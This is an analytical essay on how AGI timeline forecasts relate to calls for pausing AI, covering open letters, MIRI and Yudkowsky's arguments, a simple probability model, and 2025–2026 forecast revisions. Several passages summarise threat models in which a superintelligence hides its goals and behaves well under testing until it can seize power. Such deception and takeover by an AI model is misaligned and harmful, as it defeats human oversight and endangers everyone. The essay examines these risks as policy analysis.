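The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which everyone *knew* AGI was 30 years away. This is a harder test than a median forecast of 30 years, which could still leave a fair chance of AGI within five years.

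| Date | The request | Exit condition | Timeline stated? | Would it make sense if AGI were 30 years away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute: no training beyond GPT-4 | Six months pass | No, though the FAQ has "sooner than many expected" | Partly, as a response to misuse and lost jobs |
| Autumn 2023 | *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*: a global stop | Expert consensus on safety, or a global democratic mandate | Yes, zero to five years | Not on its main argument, but the demand for public consent would remain |
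| October 2024 | PauseAI: a treaty against unsafe training beyond GPT-4 | Proven safety and democratic control, which may never come | No, "months" or "decades" | The exit condition would, but starting at once would be hard to defend |
| October 2024 | *A Narrow Path*: no superintelligence for 20 years, then lasting international control | No single condition; a science of controllable AI comes last | No arrival date | The 20-year ban would prevent nothing, but the institutions and research could still help |

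Timelines matter more to when these halts would begin than to when they would end. Waiting for proof of safety before building superintelligence is sensible whether it is 3 years away or 30. But a ban on all systems stronger than GPT-4 would deprive people of many harmless and useful ones. If AGI were certainly 30 years away, people could have most of those systems and still stop in time, unless a halt took decades to organise.

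Only one of the four calls gives an arrival date, but shorter timelines may still have influenced the others. Campaigners have good reasons to leave a date out, because people who disagree about it can still sign and nobody can discredit the campaign when the year passes. Bengio signed a letter that had no forecast, but gave his own in an essay. Meindertsma became an activist after ChatGPT made the danger feel close, though the group he then founded says nobody knows how close it is.

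The calls also came soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Shorter timelines could explain that, but other explanations fit equally well, because the same products gave campaigners an audience and set off the commercial race that the letter's signatories complained about. Bengio is the clearest case for timelines because he describes what he believed before and after. There is no comparable record for most of the people who signed letters or joined protests.

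Some people shortened their timelines but did not call for a halt. Bengio wrote in the blog version of his testimony that LeCun, too, had shortened his estimate from decades or centuries to a few years or a couple of decades. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, the shorter estimate still gave LeCun no reason to support stopping, because he had never accepted that AI threatened humanity. Hinton did accept that, but he thought stopping was impossible.

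OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. According to PauseAI, the company's strategy assumes that a pause is impossible and that OpenAI therefore has to reach superintelligence first. *Timelines are short* quotes OpenAI's forecast to support a stop, and calls its plan to solve alignment by a deadline a recipe for failure.

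## Does "alignment cannot be solved in time" rest on difficulty, on timing, or on both?

The claim rests on both, but the harder alignment is, the less it matters when superintelligence arrives. If solving alignment would take a few decades, moving the forecast for superintelligence from 10 years away to 40 can defeat the argument. If it would take centuries, or if present methods can't do it, the same change makes little difference. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI mostly argue for the harder versions, and they admit they don't know when superintelligence will arrive.

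### Thirty years, at least

Yudkowsky roughly estimated the difficulty in his TIME article of 29 March 2023. He wrote that people had needed more than 60 years to get from the first studies of AI to the systems of that spring, and that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". By "safe" he meant only that the AI would not kill literally everyone. He thought the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute was better than nothing, but he declined to sign the letter calling for it because he knew of no plan for survival that six months would make possible.

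The 30-year figure is an analogy, not an estimate built up from a list of tasks, and it may be too low. The people who made AI more capable spent those 60 years learning by trial and error. Yudkowsky thinks safety researchers can't count on learning that way with superhuman AI, because a serious mistake on the first attempt would kill everyone. On the other hand, far more people worked on AI at the end of the 60 years than at the beginning, so a large safety field might make the same progress faster.

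He gave no arrival date. He wrote that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen when, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He came closest to a timeline in a passage about grief. His partner had written to him about a girl who had just lost a tooth, and he described the fear that she would not get a chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so he was contemplating disaster within about a dozen years, which is too soon if safety needs at least 30.

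His demands were in proportion to that gap. Besides the indefinite moratorium, he asked governments to shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He also said they should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. In notes he added over the next two days, he denied proposing a nuclear first strike, called the plan a last resort and said he did not expect governments to adopt it.

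### Why MIRI expects the first try to fail

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says the odds of aligning superintelligence "if it's built in the next decade seem extraordinarily low", but the reasons it gives have little to do with timing.

MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable AI to pursue. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the AI at all, and MIRI considers this the more fundamental difficulty. Developers train an AI by adjusting it until its outputs score well, so they shape only what they can observe. A system that behaves well in training may have the goal they wanted or a different one that produces the same behaviour there.

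MIRI uses evolution as its example of this going wrong. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and produced creatures that enjoy sugar and fat. Those tastes were a fairly good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects an AI's goals to diverge from its developers' intentions in a similar way once the AI is clever enough to find new ways of satisfying those goals.

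MIRI thinks more testing wouldn't solve this. A superintelligence with no chance of seizing power is in a different situation from one with a real chance, and if it wanted power, it would have an obvious reason to behave well until it could take it. A theory of intelligence might predict an AI's later behaviour from its behaviour in training, but researchers could properly test that theory only once, by giving a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over.

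MIRI also doubts that more funding could make up for a lack of time. It argues that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to pick out a solution that wouldn't kill everyone. Whoever set it up would have to identify the few experts who can tell good proposals from fatal ones, among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. Those experts would then need the authority to reject every proposal if all were bad. MIRI says there aren't enough such experts now, which is why it talks of generations of researchers.

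The essay also includes the timing premise, much as MIRI's briefing does. MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. But MIRI spends much more of the essay on why alignment is hard.

### Predicting that, but not when

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a date and explain why they think they don't need one. They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk repeats two of their easy calls: a lottery player won't win, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can predict the winning numbers or the path of each molecule.

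In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is relatively easy to see that physics permits some technology and that someone will eventually build it, but that predicting when has proved much harder. They don't know "even whether we have ten years left". But they think it can be easy to predict what happens to everyone "if superintelligence gets built anytime soon".

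Their online supplement has a chapter on this, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which gives the example of Leo Szilard, the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, but the warning was still worth sending. The chapter also cites the Wright brothers, who flew about two months after the *New York Times* suggested in 1903 that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

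Szilard's letter shows that a warning can be useful without a date, but not that dates are irrelevant. The letter mattered because the bomb might have been only a few years away. A similar warning in 1839 would have been just as true but much less useful to the president. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this, since their easy call includes the words "anytime soon". Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they say they know of no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, but that the threshold may also be a decade away.

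So the book's argument does depend on timing, but like PauseAI's precautionary argument, it requires only a serious chance that superintelligence will arrive early. For the book, "early" means before anyone understands how to align superintelligence.

Their evidence that AI advances arrive earlier than expected is rather selective. They point out that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it did so in July of that year. That forecast was badly wrong, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were too early as often as they were too late, and Yudkowsky's own 2017 bet may also turn out to be too early. The record is a better reason to be uncertain about timing than to expect AI soon.

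### A race between two dates

A simple model shows how the claim depends on both difficulty and timing. It assumes that dangerous AI and a solution to alignment arrive independently, and that each has its own constant chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived yet, which makes the waiting times exponentially distributed. The average wait is *a* years for dangerous AI and *s* years for a solution. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast.

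The probability density for AI arriving at time *t* is (1/a)e^(−t/a). The chance that nobody has solved alignment by then is e^(−t/s). Multiplying these and adding up over every possible *t* gives the chance that AI arrives first:

∫₀^∞ (1/a) e^(−t/a) e^(−t/s) dt = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/s) = s / (a + s)

The same result follows without the integral. If *a* is 10 and *s* is 30, AI is three times as likely as a solution to arrive at any given moment, so AI comes first three times out of four.

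| Average wait for a solution | AI comes first, if its average wait is 10 years | AI comes first, if its average wait is 40 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33% | 11% | 22 points |
| 30 years | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| 300 years | 97% | 88% | 9 points |

(The averages look longer than the medians people usually quote. In this model an average of 10 years means a median of about 7, and an average of 40 means a median of about 28.)

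Timing matters most when the difficulty is moderate, meaning that the wait for a solution is roughly as long as the wait for AI. If alignment needs 30 years of work, the longer timeline raises the chance of solving it in time from unlikely to slightly better than even. If it needs 300 years, AI still comes first nearly nine times in ten on the longer timeline. The gap between the two forecasts is widest when *s* is 20, the square root of 10 × 40, where the longer timeline lowers the chance of AI coming first from 67% to 33%.

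The pattern disappears when the chances are expressed as odds. The odds that AI comes first are *s* to *a*, so making the wait for AI four times longer always divides them by four. If people survive whenever the solution comes first, the longer wait adds exactly two bits of what Yudkowsky called dignity, however hard alignment is. But if the odds start at 30 to 1 against survival, two bits only improve them to 7.5 to 1 against.

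The model assumes that alignment, while unsolved, is equally likely to be solved at any moment, which makes an early solution fairly likely. When the average wait is 30 years, it gives a 28% chance of solving alignment in the first ten. But Yudkowsky wrote of *at least* 30 years. If the work takes exactly 30 years, the chance that AI comes first becomes 1 − e^(−30/a), where a is the average wait for AI in years. That chance is 95% when the average wait for AI is 10 years and 53% when it is 40, so the forecast now makes a difference of 42 percentage points. If the work takes exactly 300 years, AI comes first more than 99.9% of the time on either forecast.

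The same calculation can be applied to MIRI's published numbers. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. If being "moderately surprised" to wait two decades for AI means giving that about a one-in-five chance, the average wait, *a*, is around 12 years. For AI to have a 90% chance of coming first, *s* has to be nine times *a*, or about 110 years, which is a reasonable reading of "multiple generations of researchers". If *s* were only 30 years, the model would give 71%, which is still high but well below MIRI's figure. MIRI's confidence therefore depends on alignment being difficult at least as much as on AI arriving soon.

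*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is closer to the middle row of the table. It warns that "we're in a lot of trouble" if timelines are short and the field doesn't improve, but it explicitly rejects Yudkowsky's degree of pessimism. On that view, ten more years could determine whether alignment is solved in time.

### When later AI means later solutions

The model's weakest assumption is that the solution date is independent of the arrival date. If researchers can learn what they need only by studying systems that are nearly dangerous, the solution date moves with the arrival date, and extra years before those systems exist are mostly wasted.

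Suppose solving alignment takes an average of 30 years of work and dangerous AI arrives on a known date. If researchers can make progress on theory from today, their chance of failing to solve it by then is 72% when the date is 10 years away and 26% when it is 40 years away. If useful work requires nearly dangerous systems, and those appear only two years before dangerous AI, the chance of failure is 94% in both cases, so a later date doesn't help. Having ten years with those systems instead of two would lower the chance of failure to 72%.

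The best design for a halt depends on whether useful alignment work requires access to nearly dangerous systems. People who think it does have reason to prefer a conditional pause that starts late and lasts as long as possible, while those who think theory can progress now have reason to see every year of delay as useful, whenever it comes.

Some critics of the book think the last years before vastly superhuman AI matter a lot. If AIs about as good as human engineers and researchers exist for several years first, people could study them and use them for alignment research. Their existence would also make the danger much harder to ignore.

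A commenter under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently the philosopher William MacAskill himself, cared more about how gradually AI improves in the final stage of development than about when that stage comes. He often changes his mind, but he leaned towards thinking that faster AI development now would be mildly good. He reasoned that earlier AI would have less computing power available, so a runaway period of AI improving AI would be slower, and that society would wake up sooner and have longer to invest in alignment. He even thought it would have been good if the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI began, had discovered algorithms as efficient as the human brain, because people would then have had to build up the hardware, which is slower and easier to control than software.

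MIRI argues that weaker systems won't teach people enough to align superintelligence, because many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. It also argues that using unaligned AI to do alignment research is itself unsafe. Yudkowsky was blunter in TIME, writing that OpenAI's plan was to make a future AI "do our AI alignment homework" and that any sensible person should panic on hearing it.

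If MIRI is right to be pessimistic about tests, a few extra years of theory would also achieve less, because nobody could fully check the theory in advance. But the things MIRI says are missing include people who can recognise a bad proposal. A small field needs years to train them, and it can do so before any dangerous system appears. Extra years therefore have some value even on MIRI's account, though perhaps not very much if there are only ten.

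### A shortage of time, a wrong method, or the wrong researchers

People use "alignment cannot be solved in time" for arguments that respond quite differently to a change in the forecast.

The simplest version is the time-gap argument, in which researchers know roughly how to proceed but need 30 years and have 12. Every extra year helps, so slower AI progress would do as well as a halt, and a larger and better alignment field might too. This is also the version that a forecast of longer timelines can defeat. MIRI's case against a crash programme matters a good deal here, because without it someone could accept the gap and ask governments for research money instead of a moratorium.

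According to the wrong-method argument, the present way of building AI can't produce an aligned superintelligence however long people persist with it. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that surviving superhuman AI would take new scientific insights and probably systems not made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". MIRI believes that safer ways to build AI exist in principle but calls them a long-term hope. On this view, more time before superintelligence arrives helps only if developers use it to change their methods. They have little commercial reason to do so while the present methods keep working.

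A longer forecast doesn't answer this argument, and most critics attack its account of the methods. One participant in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI said that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality. He said he wouldn't be surprised if most advanced AIs turned out more ethical than most people, because companies want helpful and patient products. MIRI replies that an AI can give the right answers in an ethics test without having human values. Kraus's Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled and perhaps can't: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

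Soares and Yudkowsky's advice that people should first make themselves more intelligent rests on the smarter-humans argument. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another part of the book's supplement, says that alignment is "likely solvable in principle" but looks far beyond what today's researchers could do on the first critical try. In a forum exchange, Yudkowsky shortened the advice to "back off and augment" and denied expecting anyone to solve the problem with a clever theory on paper.

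Yudkowsky and Soares sound less certain about this plan in the supplement than Yudkowsky does in his slogan. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They consider it the most promising of several things humanity could try after a shutdown, and want people to pursue the others too. They expect few problems in aligning the enhanced people, who would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They also think AI designed narrowly for biotechnology might speed up the work. Yudkowsky had said in TIME that he might allow an exception to the moratorium for AI trained only on biology, though he would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters.

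One objection is that the plan may only move the difficulty elsewhere. Anyone who thinks that AI researchers as capable as the best humans couldn't solve alignment needs a reason to believe enhanced humans could. When a reader asked how they would do it, Yudkowsky replied that they could use whatever approach they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He had some guesses, but thought any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder". Another reader complained that no science makes its newcomers rediscover the foundations. The complaint is fair, and Yudkowsky's answer gives outsiders little basis for guessing how long the enhanced researchers would need.

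Timing still matters to the smarter-humans argument, because it implies that alignment cannot be solved until enhanced people are ready to work on it. If the enhancement worked only on embryos, the first people to benefit would need about 25 years to grow up and train, even if the technology were ready today. Suppose the whole process, including developing the technology, took 40 years. AI would then come first 98% of the time if its average wait was 10 years, and 63% of the time if its average wait was 40. If AI were forecast to take 200 years, a halt on these grounds would look premature, since people might enhance themselves well before then without a halt.

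### Would anyone ever be able to prove it safe?

The same participant in the 2023 debate raised a problem for anyone who thinks alignment is very hard. He saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system is safe. The main worry about advanced AI is that it might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, so an examination that found nothing wrong would not prove it safe. He doubted that anyone could meet this standard of proof in decades, "or perhaps even centuries", without an extraordinary advance in understanding what goes on inside these systems.

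He concluded that governments would probably extend a temporary pause by default. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. The drawbacks he listed included losing whatever AI would have done for medicine and prosperity in the meantime.

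Some of the people who answered the critic accepted most of this. One said that strong restrictions should last forever on any system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". He wanted only safe systems to be built, which nobody could yet do. He compared a pause to a ban on nuclear tests that still allows laboratory work, and he expected experts to approve particular kinds of AI as they learned to make each one safe. On this account, a halt could end for one kind of AI at a time, without anyone having to prove anything about AI in general. The critic objected that "moratorium" normally means building nothing until it is over.

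Another respondent thought the critic was worrying about the wrong policy. The respondent argued that a pause doesn't have to be indefinite to be useful, and that calling for one might do good in other ways, even if a permanent ban would be a mistake. This supports the case for a pause of a few years to do research, but not Yudkowsky's case, because he thinks a few years aren't enough.

Yudkowsky and MIRI can reply differently, because neither asks for proof. Yudkowsky said explicitly in TIME that his standard was not perfect safety. MIRI's condition for ending the wait is a scientific consensus, and scientists reach consensus on many things that nobody can prove. Yudkowsky and Soares also make clear in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they don't want the wait to last forever.

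The disagreement is partly about which date matters, because researchers might know how to align an AI well before they can show they have done it. The critic thinks AI may be reasonably safe by default, or become so as safety research proceeds alongside the rest of AI, while a convincing demonstration could be centuries away. A halt that waits for the demonstration would then hold back safe AI for most of that time. Yudkowsky and MIRI can't separate the two dates so easily, because they expect only one attempt, and relying on an unconfirmed method would gamble with everyone's life.

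However, MIRI's own argument makes the demonstration hard to imagine. If researchers can properly test a theory of alignment only by giving a superintelligence the chance to take over, it isn't clear what evidence would bring scientists to a consensus beforehand. They would have to trust the theory without that test. Engineers do something similar when they send a probe to a planet where they have never landed anything, but they can rely on well-tested physics. MIRI says the field is nowhere near having a comparable theory of how an AI's behaviour in training relates to what it will do afterwards.

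## What happened to the calls when forecasts lengthened in 2025 and partly shortened again in 2026?

Calls to stop or slow frontier AI did not fade when some prominent forecasts lengthened in 2025. That October, while the forecasts were still lengthening, tens of thousands of people asked for a ban on superintelligence. In 2026 the forecasts moved part of the way back, and in July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a much milder request, for the means to slow development if it became necessary. If shorter timelines were the main reason people asked for a halt, one would expect the stronger request to come when forecasts were shortening. But this is a weak test, because the best-known forecasters moved their dates by only about three years and other alarming events occurred in the same months.

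### How far the forecasts moved

The best record of the change comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 they and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies develop AI unchecked until a superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

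AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates over several years for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, and stayed there for two years. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028. He credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing, but suspected that he found it convincing because of events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. By August his median was the end of 2029, and in November he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In January 2026 he gave December 2030.

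Lifland's forecast started later and moved in the same direction, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed the July change to "downlift", meaning that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to corrections of mistakes in the group's timelines model. Since those corrections were not new evidence about AI, slower progress accounts for only part of his revision.

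In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone comes before AGI, so Kokotajlo's new date is not a return to the 2028 date he gave for AGI a year earlier. Their AGI dates moved about a year and a half earlier, which undid roughly half of the lengthening.

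They had several reasons for the change. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The forecasters now thought this length was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one. With a four-month doubling time, this alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 is 1.6 doublings). His revision therefore reflected both observed progress and a judgement that less progress was needed.

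Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again that August and added a simpler way to forecast the automated coder. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would give, and (*u* − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is:

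d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. But nobody knows *u* very well. With 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, the wait becomes 44 months and the date spring 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in April 2026. With that estimate and a doubling time of three and a half months, which the authors derive from the same company's surveys, the formula gives the beginning of 2027. They suspect that Anthropic's employees overestimate their own uplift.

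In the August update, the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing progress. This matters in an argument about a halt because a forecaster whose dates allowed for government action, and who came to expect a successful halt, would report a later date. That later date would not be evidence that the halt was unnecessary.

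| Forecast | Around the start of 2025 | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 (April) |
| Lifland: AGI | 2032 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 (April) |
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 (April) |
| Lifland: automated coder | – | early 2032 | mid-2030 (April) |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 2031 | – | October 2032 (July) |
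| Forecasting Research Institute experts: AGI | – | – | 2050 (April and May) |

Forecasters on Metaculus also moved their dates later during 2025. In July 2026, their date for weakly general AI, the easier of the site's two questions, was August 2028, a little over two years away. Their date in March 2023 had also been a little over two years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a much later date. Its median expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and its median superforecaster said 2047. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That test is demanding, but hardly more so than Kokotajlo's. The two forecasts are about twenty years apart, so switching from one to the other would change a person's timeline far more than Kokotajlo or Lifland changed theirs in 2025.

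Scott Alexander's forecast falls in between. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, preferring Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, so his numbers don't independently confirm theirs.

### The trouble with putting a year in the title

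As Kokotajlo's dates moved later, critics said the label "AI 2027" had failed. They included Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist long sceptical of language models.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied that they had never been confident of 2027. It was their mode, the single year they thought most likely, while their medians at publication were 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland). They complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. Some had also mistaken the default date on the group's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

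The mode and median of a forecast can be very far apart. The hypothetical unsure forecaster described earlier had a median 15 years away, but a mode, the single most likely moment, only about a year and a half away. A reporter who used the mode one year and the median the next would announce a delay of more than a decade, although the forecaster had not changed the forecast.

The newspapers were still right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by reporting that he has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026.

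The authors also chose the title themselves. Kokotajlo said that a footnote on the scenario's front page gave their medians, which were somewhat later, but far more people see a title than read a footnote. One critic feared that by 2028 people would remember the whole alignment field the way they remember the predictions of apocalypse in 2012. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern. He thought the group should probably have made its uncertainty clearer, or taken the time to move the scenario's events later once Kokotajlo's median reached 2028, and said they had not expected so many readers. The critic thought more disclaimers would have been useless, because the precise storyline and long technical appendices made the forecast look more certain than its authors were.

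Yudkowsky disliked the title for much the same reason. In December 2025, during the dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines, he wrote that it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, partly at the expense of more cooperative people. He added that he had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Kokotajlo was surprised. The group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his silence might have been an error. Kokotajlo had for a while argued for the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which he now thought would have been better.

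Others defended the title. One commenter thought that nobody would hold the date against the authors if AI had advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it hadn't. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that people who believe the danger is that close should say so loudly, so that others can act on the warning and correct them if it proves wrong. This seems fair to Kokotajlo, who published his dates and then his revisions. But campaigners who never endorsed 2027 may still suffer if the public groups them with those who did.

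### A request that ignores the date

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had already argued in April 2025 that campaigners should talk less about timelines. She thought the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, so it was time to work on solutions. She also thought most changes in forecasts made no difference to anyone with a strong proposal. She wrote that PauseAI's proposal works in a wide range of scenarios because it does not depend on exactly how far AI has come since GPT-4.

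She also worried about how people used the forecasts. She had seen some abandon projects that might do the most good in 2029 and lose a few months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median date as a deadline. That is a mistake even for someone who fully accepts the forecast, because a median of 2028 leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes later, and a project may do some good before it peaks.

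One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single year but strongly disagreed that campaigners already knew all they needed. The commenter argued that people who have read about AI for years may take the danger for granted, but most of those who could act on it do not, and that evidence-based forecasts had already persuaded people in governments to pay attention. Elmore replied that timelines frighten newcomers and lead them to quibble over the dates, and that politicians would listen more once the public was worried. The commenter pointed out that formal models sometimes give later dates than people hear from AI companies or at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they can calm people as well as alarm them.

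They were partly talking about different people. Elmore was advising campaigners who had already chosen their request and would not change it because of a new forecast. A minister who has never thought about superintelligence will naturally ask when it might arrive. PauseAI's threshold also reflects a belief about timing, however rough, because someone had to decide that GPT-4 was close enough to danger to stop there.

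### Exhaustion and crying wolf

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post published about two months after *AI 2027*, argues that constant alarm does harm too. Its author, a member of the community around LessWrong since 2011, thought the community's basic strategy for two decades had been to frighten people into giving money, recruiting others or doing alignment research.

The post compares two emergencies. People in a burning house should be alarmed, because they have to act at once. A house sinking into quicksand over decades may be just as deadly, but nobody can stay in a state of emergency for that long. People who tried would exhaust themselves and still have the same problem. The author had seen fear lead people to deceive others and treat outsiders as unimportant, and thought some of the dread came from old personal pain and not from AI.

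As a remedy, the author proposed a kind of stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far. If the situation in January 2028 felt basically as it did in mid-2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The author did not ask anyone to give up that focus before then, and had ordered a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Another worry was that *AI 2027* might be impossible to refute, because people could say the warning had worked if its predictions failed.

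The first person to reply objected to the date. They said most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period and did not expect anything terrible by 2028, so about four-fifths of them would learn little from the test. Kokotajlo said in the discussion that he had sincerely thought the timeline was that short, and that he now put even odds on the end of 2028. He had also found it "really nice, psychologically" to have his timelines lengthening again.

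Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ended without AGI, his new median would be the date by which his original forecast reaches 62.5%, because that is halfway through the remaining 75%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2034 and 2045, that date is about 2039. He should therefore move his median back by about five years, which wouldn't mean his original forecast was wrong. He should still take near-term AGI seriously, because his forecast would give it a one-in-three chance by 2034.

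To an outsider, this would look like crying wolf, because the danger is always a few years off and the expert names a new year each time one passes. A participant in the discussion thought that most people can't make use of a 10% chance of disaster and round it to "never" or "certainly". If that is right, campaigners who publicise an early date will lose some trust when it passes, even if they gave honest odds. It is hard to say how much *AI 2027* has reduced trust in anyone so far, since 2027 has not yet come.

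### The calls of October 2025 and summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). At about the same time, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from the end of 2029 to 2030. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed the statement and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

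Hinton signed too. He had refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought China would carry on if America stopped. His own forecast had hardly moved since then, so a shorter timeline can't explain why he signed this time. The new text named no country and did not say when a prohibition should start, which may have made signing easier for someone who doubted that a pause was practical.

The signatories disagreed about what the statement asked for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions fit the text because it calls for a ban that would end when scientists agree on safety.

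Timing did play a part in how the institute presented the statement. Its press release put superintelligence less than ten years away in the view of leading experts, and quoted Bengio as saying that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". A change from 2027 to 2030 leaves both claims standing. The institute also put forward a reason that has nothing to do with dates. It had commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. (Its president's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is a stretch. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation, but a person can want some rules and still want to win a race.)

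The next big call came on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Their central request was for Washington to back joint work between countries on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the call.

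Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. It called for a slowdown to gain an extra year or two, and proposed outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In a single update that April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their own AGI forecasts by about as much time as Amodei hoped to gain.

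| Call | The request | Exit condition | Kokotajlo's forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | No development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Moving later |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Build the tools for slowing automated AI development | None, because nothing has to stop yet | Earlier than in January |
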